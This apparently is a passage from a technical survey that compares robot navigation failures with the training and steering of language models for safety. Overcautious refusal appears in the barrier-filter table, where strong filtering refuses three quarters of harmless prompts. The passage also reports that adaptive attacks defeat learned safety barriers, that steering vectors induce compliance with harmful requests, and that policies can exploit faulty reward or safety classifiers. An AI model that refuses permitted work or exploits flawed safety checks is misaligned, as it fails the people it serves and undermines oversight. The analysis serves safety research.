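| Llama 3.1 8B | With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.28 |

For Qwen, OGPSA recovered almost all of the loss in instruction following and kept nearly all of the safety gain. For Llama, it recovered about 60 percent of the loss, but resistance to the toxic WildChat requests fell from 59.4 to 45.8 percent. Mixing in general data reduced safety far more than OGPSA did in both models.

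Sun and colleagues also report that OGPSA raised the average gain over ten benchmarks from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama. This average is the mean of the relative changes from the original model, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 additional points for Qwen. For Llama, it contributes 15.8 points, more than the total increase of 13.2, so the average gain over the other nine tests fell. The individual scores are better evidence for the method than this average.

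### How far the protection reaches

OGPSA's constraint concerns only the gradients of the reference losses at the current parameters. Suppose a reference loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$ and training starts at (1, 0), where the gradient points along the first axis. A step of length 0.01 along the second axis raises the loss by 0.00005. If training recomputes the gradient after every step and always moves at right angles to it, 100 such steps raise the loss by 0.005. If training keeps using the original gradient, the same 100 steps lead to (1, 1) and raise the loss by 0.5, a hundred times as much.

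The experiments show the same effect. With DPO alone, Qwen's score on SimpleQA fell from 3.33 to 1.57. OGPSA kept it at 3.35 when it recomputed its reference gradients every five steps, but when it never recomputed them, the score fell to 1.50, no better than with DPO alone. Training took only about 78 steps, so the protected directions went out of date quickly. Recomputing them slows the damage but does not reverse it, because OGPSA never follows the reference gradients downhill. Unlike De Luca's controllers, it has no term that corrects existing errors.

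Protection also depends on the reference examples, but a designer can't predict from their subject alone which abilities they will protect, and has to test the ones that matter. The DPO experiments suggest that each reference set protects its own subject, since the SimpleQA score was 1.94 with a single reference gradient from helpful answers and 3.17 with one from truthful answers. But with 200 school mathematics problems as the only reference set, Qwen still scored 3.44 on SimpleQA after imitation training, compared with 0.79 without OGPSA.

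Using more examples protects the higher-ranked objective more broadly but leaves fewer directions for updates on the lower-ranked one. When Niu and colleagues increased NSPO's sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the null space shrank, so general ability improved and safety got worse. A stricter eigenvalue threshold had the same effect. Even with the objectives ranked, the designer still has to tune the trade-off between them, using sample size and threshold instead of the weights in a sum.

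If the whole gradient of the lower-ranked objective lies in protected directions, the projected step is zero and training on that objective stops, even if a tiny sacrifice elsewhere would bring a large improvement. Niu and colleagues prove that some step along their projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse, but a step of zero length also satisfies this. Safety can stall this way under NSPO and OGPSA, while under SafeGrad the customer's task can. Stalling the customer's task is the right outcome for malicious data, but it could also hinder legitimate work, such as training a model to analyse malware. OGPSA with two reference gradients is unlikely to stall completely because it blocks only two directions among billions, but for the same reason it leaves most of the model's abilities without explicit protection.

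### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

Reinforcement learning offers a stricter kind of non-interference. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing what the best policy is. Their answer is potential-based reward shaping. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

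$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the learner discounts each further step. The function $\Phi$ can be any potential over states, but here high values are the preferred ones. For example, $\Phi$ might rise as a robot gets closer to its goal.

Over a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

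The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the states where an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless task with a bounded $\Phi$ and $\gamma<1$, the last term fades to zero, which leaves the same result. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

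Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment. They discuss a program that steered a simulated bicycle and learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward a goal but not penalized for moving away. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the extra reward adds up to zero around any closed loop, just as a gradient does.

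The guarantee covers entire policies, not just small steps or sampled data, so shaping cannot rule out an unsafe policy that is already the best one. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. A short route takes two steps and passes through a hazard, and a safe route takes three. Their returns are 9 and 8.1, so the hazardous route is better. The designer then sets $\Phi=-100$ at the hazard and zero elsewhere. Entering the hazard subtracts 90 from the return, but leaving it one step later adds 100, or 90 after discounting, so the hazardous route still returns 9.

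Shaping can't even break a tie between two equally good policies, whereas a secondary task in an arm's null space does select among equally good postures. The shaped reward may steer the robot away from the hazard for a while during training, but a learner that finds the best policy will eventually go through it. To prevent this, the designer needs a constraint, or a penalty for entering the hazard that leaving does not cancel. In this example, any such penalty above 0.9 makes the safe route better.

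## Which robotics results carry over to learned policies

Learned policies combine signals with the same formulas as robots, but a theorem about robots applies to them only if its assumptions still hold. The argument for carrying the results over is short. Robots stall or oscillate because their steering signals cancel or overshoot, and learned policies add up signals in the same way, so they should fail in the same way. The argument needs four premises:

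1. Whatever the signals move travels through a space with fixed forbidden regions.
2. The signals are known and smooth.
3. The system follows the combined signal.
4. The goal is a single point.

### Testing the premises

When a guidance field steers a robot arm around furniture, the forbidden regions are physical and stay fixed unless someone moves the furniture. Text has no comparable regions. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats text generation as a system whose state is the text so far. Each step appends a token, so the state can't stay the same or return to an earlier value. A chatbot therefore can't stand still or drive in circles as a robot can, and the nearest equivalents are refusing and repeating itself.

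During training, the parameters can pass through values that would make the policy unsafe, as long as the policy doesn't act in the real world while it learns. The argument that some robots must get stuck behind an obstacle therefore doesn't limit training. It also doesn't apply to a policy that samples its actions at random, because two robots at the same place can go different ways.

The signals that steer a learned policy come from networks instead of formulas and are often not smooth. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, design a safety filter that requires a toxicity score with two continuous derivatives, which many classifiers lack. They suggest running the filter on a smooth approximation of the classifier. If its score is everywhere within $\eta$ of the original, a filter that keeps a margin larger than $\eta$ on the approximation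 also keeps the original score within its limit. This can solve the smoothness problem, but it doesn't make the original score accurate.

A robot keeps following the combined signal until the signal is zero. Many methods for steering language models don't work like this. A language model represents each token by a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to this state at a chosen layer,

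$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

and the later layers process the result as usual. If two such vectors cancel, nothing stops. The model just answers as if nobody had steered it. Training is closer to the robot's case, since a zero gradient does bring it to a halt, although optimisers such as AdamW follow the combined gradient only roughly.

A learned policy's goal is rarely a single point. Many different replies can be both helpful and harmless, and competing training objectives allow a range of reasonable compromises, so a gradient that pushes the policy to one side may do no harm. But it's harder to recognise when the policy has stalled, because nobody can measure the remaining distance to the goal.

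Robot arms with learned policies meet the premises best, and they do get trapped. *SafeLoop* (2026) compares two responses to danger for a pretrained policy called PI-0. Drawing new random actions from the current position gave a hazard rate of 16.6 percent, while moving the arm back to an earlier, stable position gave 5.2 percent. According to the paper, an arm can become wedged or start to oscillate against an object, and a new action may not free it. These traps come from contact with objects, so they are not evidence that two steering signals cancelled.

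### The objection from high dimensions

The strongest reason to doubt that robotics results about local minima carry over to training is the number of parameters. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upward in every direction. If each of $d$ curvatures were independently as likely to be positive as negative, only one in $2^d$ points with zero gradient would be a minimum, or about one in a million for $d=20$. A language model has billions of parameters, so many researchers expect saddle points to vastly outnumber poor minima. This calculation is only suggestive, because real curvatures are not independent.

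Gradient descent rarely gets stuck at saddle points. A saddle point is strict if the loss curves downward in at least one direction there. Lee and colleagues (2016) prove in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that if a twice continuously differentiable loss has only strict saddles, gradient descent with a random start and small enough constant steps almost surely converges to a local minimum, unless the loss falls without bound. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to losses whose equilibria form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points.

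Rimon and Koditschek relied on the same fact when they accepted saddle points in their navigation functions. But they also proved that the goal was the only minimum, whereas the theorem for gradient descent doesn't rule out other minima. The robot in front of two obstacles also avoids the saddles, but it still ends up in a local minimum. The objection therefore depends on the unproved claim that poor minima are rare.

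Escaping saddle points can take too long to be useful. A single saddle seldom causes a long delay, but a chain of them can. Suppose that during the delay at one saddle, the distance between the parameters and the curve leading into the next saddle shrinks, then later grows back at the same rate. Each delay then lasts as long as all the earlier ones combined, giving delays of 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The twentieth is 262,144 times as long as the first. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proves that exponential delays can occur with ordinary functions and fairly natural random starts. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that they can occur with only two parameters.

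This reply is weaker than it sounds, because Du and colleagues also show that gradient descent with small random perturbations escapes saddle points in polynomial time. Ordinary training already has some noise because it computes gradients on random batches.

A better reply is that the theorem concerns the gradient of one smooth loss. A sum with fixed weights qualifies, but PCGrad and MGDA do not follow the gradient of any fixed loss. When training uses a multiplier, the desired solution is a saddle point of the combined objective, so a theorem about avoiding saddles does not help training reach it. The policy and its multiplier circled such a point in the earlier example.

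At a Pareto stationary point, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With $d$ parameters and $n$ objectives, this gives $d$ equations in $d+n-1$ unknowns, because $n-1$ of the weights are free. The solutions therefore usually form an $(n-1)$-dimensional surface. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) shows that, for suitable losses, the points and their weights together form a smooth surface of this kind. With two objectives, the surface is a curve, and MGDA can stop anywhere on it.

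Training may not end at a bad stopping point, even when there are many. The weighted loss at a Pareto stationary point may curve downward in some direction perpendicular to the gradients. If the parameters drift slightly in that direction, the step MGDA computes from the shortest combination of the two gradients moves them farther away, as it would near a saddle. In a large network, many poor points may have such a direction.

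On balance, the objection makes poor local minima an unlikely main cause of trouble when training on a fixed weighted sum. It doesn't address the oscillation that multipliers cause. It also gives little reason to dismiss local minima at run time, when a robot moves in two or three dimensions. None of the plateaus in multi-objective alignment described earlier has a proven link to cancelling gradients.

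### Several steering vectors at once

Activation steering offers a direct test of whether separately made signals interfere. To make a vector for conciseness, for example, researchers average the hidden states for concise answers and subtract the average for other answers. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) made such vectors for five tones of voice and five personality traits, then added as many as three at a time.

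The vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45. If both have length 1, their sum moves the state only 0.55 units along each. Among the personality traits, one vector was up to 2.8 times as long as another at the same layer. If the concise and expert vectors differed by that much, their sum would move the state 0.26 units backward along the shorter one. A long task gradient makes safety worse in the same way.

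The next table gives the paper's main measure, the geometric mean of the improvements in the target attributes on a scale from 0 to 10. The measure gets a minus sign if any attribute fails to improve. ORBIT, the paper's method, rotates the hidden state toward a combined target instead of adding vectors, and can also add a small push.

| Model and attributes | Addition: one | two | three | ORBIT: one | two | three |
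|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 2.52 | 0.44 | −0.13 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 4.36 | 2.32 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tones | 3.31 | 1.18 | −0.02 | 3.30 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, traits | 2.84 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.13 | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 2.54 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 2.94 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 1.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.52 | 1.67 | 1.22 |

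In every row, the gain from addition drops sharply with a second vector. Cancellation can't fully explain this, because ORBIT's gain drops too. The measure becomes stricter with each added attribute. Ghasemi and colleagues also set the strength for each combination to the largest value that kept the text coherent, so several vectors had to share one limit on total strength.

ORBIT steers a token only toward the attributes that its hidden state currently opposes. For two exactly opposite attributes, this rule would always steer toward the weaker one, so the steering could alternate between them, much like the abrupt switching that made a robot chatter near a wall. This alternation is still only a prediction for text.

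Adding vectors can work well if they are nearly perpendicular. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined vectors for the language of the answer, for brevity and for complying with harmful requests. Each vector was added at the layer where it worked best alone. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the language vector had strength 4 at layer 6, and the other two had strength 6 at layer 14. The Qwen models needed strengths of 40 to 80, because their hidden states have a different scale.

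Steering a model's language and compliance together worked better, on average, than written instructions to the same effect in all four models. Steering language and brevity together usually worked worse than instructions. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because the language and brevity vectors are less perpendicular, but their overlap is slight and positive, so they don't oppose each other. The baseline may matter more, because models readily obey instructions to be brief but often refuse instructions to comply with harmful requests, which makes instructions much easier to beat when compliance is the goal. Steering with all three vectors together also beat instructions in every model, though the results varied more from language to language.

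Garbled text is a poor sign of conflict, because a single strong vector can produce it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered a Qwen model toward one kind of behaviour. All 313 answers were coherent enough to pass at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a model steered toward several traits at strength 2.5 repeated "it", "just" and "right" in long, meaningless loops. Excessive strength would explain these loops as well as a conflict between the traits would, even though they resemble a robot going in circles.

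Mixing two signals can make text more coherent. *Creative Collision* (2026) blends vectors for the styles of two directors. The vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.29, so if each has length 1, their average has length 0.80. At strengths of 1.5 and above, the blend gave more coherent text than either vector alone because it disturbed the hidden state less. It also pushed the text toward each style only about 65 percent as much as that style's own vector did.

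The closest result in text to a basin of attraction comes from steering with a single vector. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers a model between calm and stormy prose, with vectors 5 to 50 percent as long as the average hidden state. Steering the model from calm to storm was easier than steering it back. The text already written acts as a second signal, since the model tends to continue in the same style. The vector may also simply be less effective in one direction.

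### Barrier filters on generated text

Safety filters for text act either on hidden states or on the choice of the next token. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe answers, and uses these networks as barrier functions. When a hidden state falls on the unsafe side, a formula like the one used for the robot moves it back.

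$\alpha$ did not affect where the robot stalled. It matters more here, because the filter acts only after a violation, and $\alpha$ then sets the strength of the pull. The table shows results for a small Qwen model, in percent. Adaptive attacks are prompts an attacker optimised against the defended model. MMLU measures general knowledge, and GSM8K measures school mathematics.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
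|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

At high strength the model refuses three quarters of harmless prompts, much as an overcautious robot won't go through a doorway. Tran and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.01 and say that it preserves the model's usefulness. The MMLU results support this, but the mathematics score fell by almost half even at the weakest setting. On three larger models, the mathematics score barely changed.

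They also combined 14 barriers, each trained on a different category of harm. A single barrier reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.8 to 4.7 percent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 percent. Many safety signals can therefore help each other. But each barrier also worked on the other categories, so these signals mostly agreed, and the experiment provides little evidence about conflicting ones. The method merges the barriers into a smooth version of their minimum. If two equally violated barriers had opposite gradients, the merged gradient would be zero and the filter would have no direction to push, just as the sideways pushes from two obstacles cancel midway between them.

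A filter can also lose its influence on the output. Singh and colleagues extend a filter from *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* that controls the toxicity of the last token by changing only the first. Where the classifier's gradient is zero, changing the first token has no immediate effect on the score. Near such a point, the required correction grows without bound, as joint speeds did near an arm's singularity. In 150 simulated runs of a two-token model, the earlier filter never crossed the toxicity limit, but its median closest approach to the limit was 0.08. Adding an explicit margin raised this to 0.34.

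The clearest case of two signals cancelling is contrastive decoding, which subtracts $\alpha$ times a deliberately unsafe model's scores for each possible next token from the normal model's scores. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced harmful answers from 12.3 to 6.6 percent, but the quality of answers that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. The formula suggests that, because the unsafe model was a variant of the normal one, their shared knowledge of language largely cancels at $\alpha=1$, which makes sensible and senseless tokens about equally likely.

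Hu and colleagues therefore intervene only when a second model, the guard, detects harm. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens, and if the guard detects harm in them, it deletes them and tries again. With contrastive decoding at full strength, quality was 49.6 and 4.6 percent of answers were harmful. A new draft may also be unsafe, so the system makes at most five attempts. *RBCBF* describes such recurring violations as a common problem with adversarial prompts, and reduces them by using the risk that has built up along the text to decide how far to go back. This cycle of violation and correction is the closest equivalent in text generation to a robot's oscillation.

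Miyaoka and Inoue filter single tokens. Their barrier function $h$ is a classifier's score for how positive a text is, and a token $t$ may follow the text $x$ only if

$$h(x\oplus t)\ge\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $x\oplus t$ is the text with the token added. At $\gamma=1$ the score may never fall. In tests with Llama 3, the filter then rejected about 10,500 candidates for every 30 tokens it produced, compared with 299 to 575 at lower settings, and each token took four times as long. The text did not stop, but the search for a permitted next step nearly did.

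The filter also checks only one token ahead, so it can reject the beginning of a sentence such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The insult has to come before the compliment, just as a robot has to move away from its goal to leave a dead end. Miyaoka and Inoue address this with something like a planner, generating three tokens at a time and judging only the result.

Text systems usually stop by refusing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act is not always safe, for example in a moving car, and that detecting a danger does not show how to escape it. Their guardrail replaces a risky action with a safe one. In simulated driving and online shopping, it kept language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while still letting them do their tasks.

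### When the safety signal is wrong

A robot's sensors can misjudge distance, and false readings made Choi's robot detect obstacles that did not exist, but distance to a wall was clearly the right thing to measure. A learned safety signal estimates something much vaguer, and a policy that follows it may settle on behavior that is unsafe but wrongly estimated to be safe.

Miyaoka and Inoue's strictest setting shows this on a small scale. Under the filter, one text that began "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The classifier's score rose with every token. The classifier was trained on complete texts, but here it scored fragments. A separate language model also rated the texts at this setting as the most positive, so the filter worked to some extent, but partly by producing text that nobody would want.

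Tran and colleagues' barriers have a similar weakness. They were trained on answers with one label each, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer were labeled unsafe. On a Gemma model, ordinary attacks never succeeded against the filter, but adaptive attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the barriers being correct, and Singh and colleagues likewise limit theirs to the classifier's score. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) identifies a general cause. Users' prompts determine the text a filter has to classify, and that text may differ from anything in the filter's training data.

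Repeated attempts make such errors more likely to matter. Suppose a guard misses 2 percent of unsafe drafts and the model keeps writing unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guard misses at least one of the first draft and five retries is $1-0.98^6$, or 11 percent. Training gives a policy far more chances to exploit a mistake in its reward or cost model. Evaluating the finished policy with the same models won't reveal the mistake.

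### Predictions and evidence

The table matches each failure in robots with its counterparts in learned policies.

| Failure in robots | Counterpart at run time | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Observed in robot arms, mostly as wedging against objects. In text, stormy prose that is hard to calm is a partial match. | Only predicted: a poor minimum of the weighted loss. |
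| Resting point pushed away from the goal | Observed: safer arms that succeed less often, and chatbots that refuse harmless requests. | Observed: safety training that reduces general ability. |
| Slow escape from a saddle point | Only predicted. | Proved possible without noise, but only predicted for large networks. |
| Stall at a safety filter | Observed in vehicles that block each other. In text, observed as a slow search for permitted tokens. | Only predicted: a projected step of zero. |
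| Signals that cancel or drown each other out | Observed in contrastive decoding, and likely when several steering vectors are added. Contradicted for 14 safety barriers that mostly agreed. | Observed: a reward for brevity that outweighed accuracy. |
| Oscillation from delayed correction | Observed in text as violations that recur after each rollback. | Observed: costs and multipliers that swing around their targets. |
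| Chattering at an abrupt switch | Only predicted: text that alternates between two attributes. | Only predicted: updates that alternate between reward and safety. |
| Unavoidable failure from some starts | Predicted for robot policies without memory or randomness. Contradicted for text, which has no fixed obstacle to go around. | Contradicted: parameters can pass through unsafe values. |
| False obstacles from faulty sensors | Observed: hashtags that a classifier rates as positive, and attacks that a learned barrier misses. | Observed with a hand-written reward: the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. |
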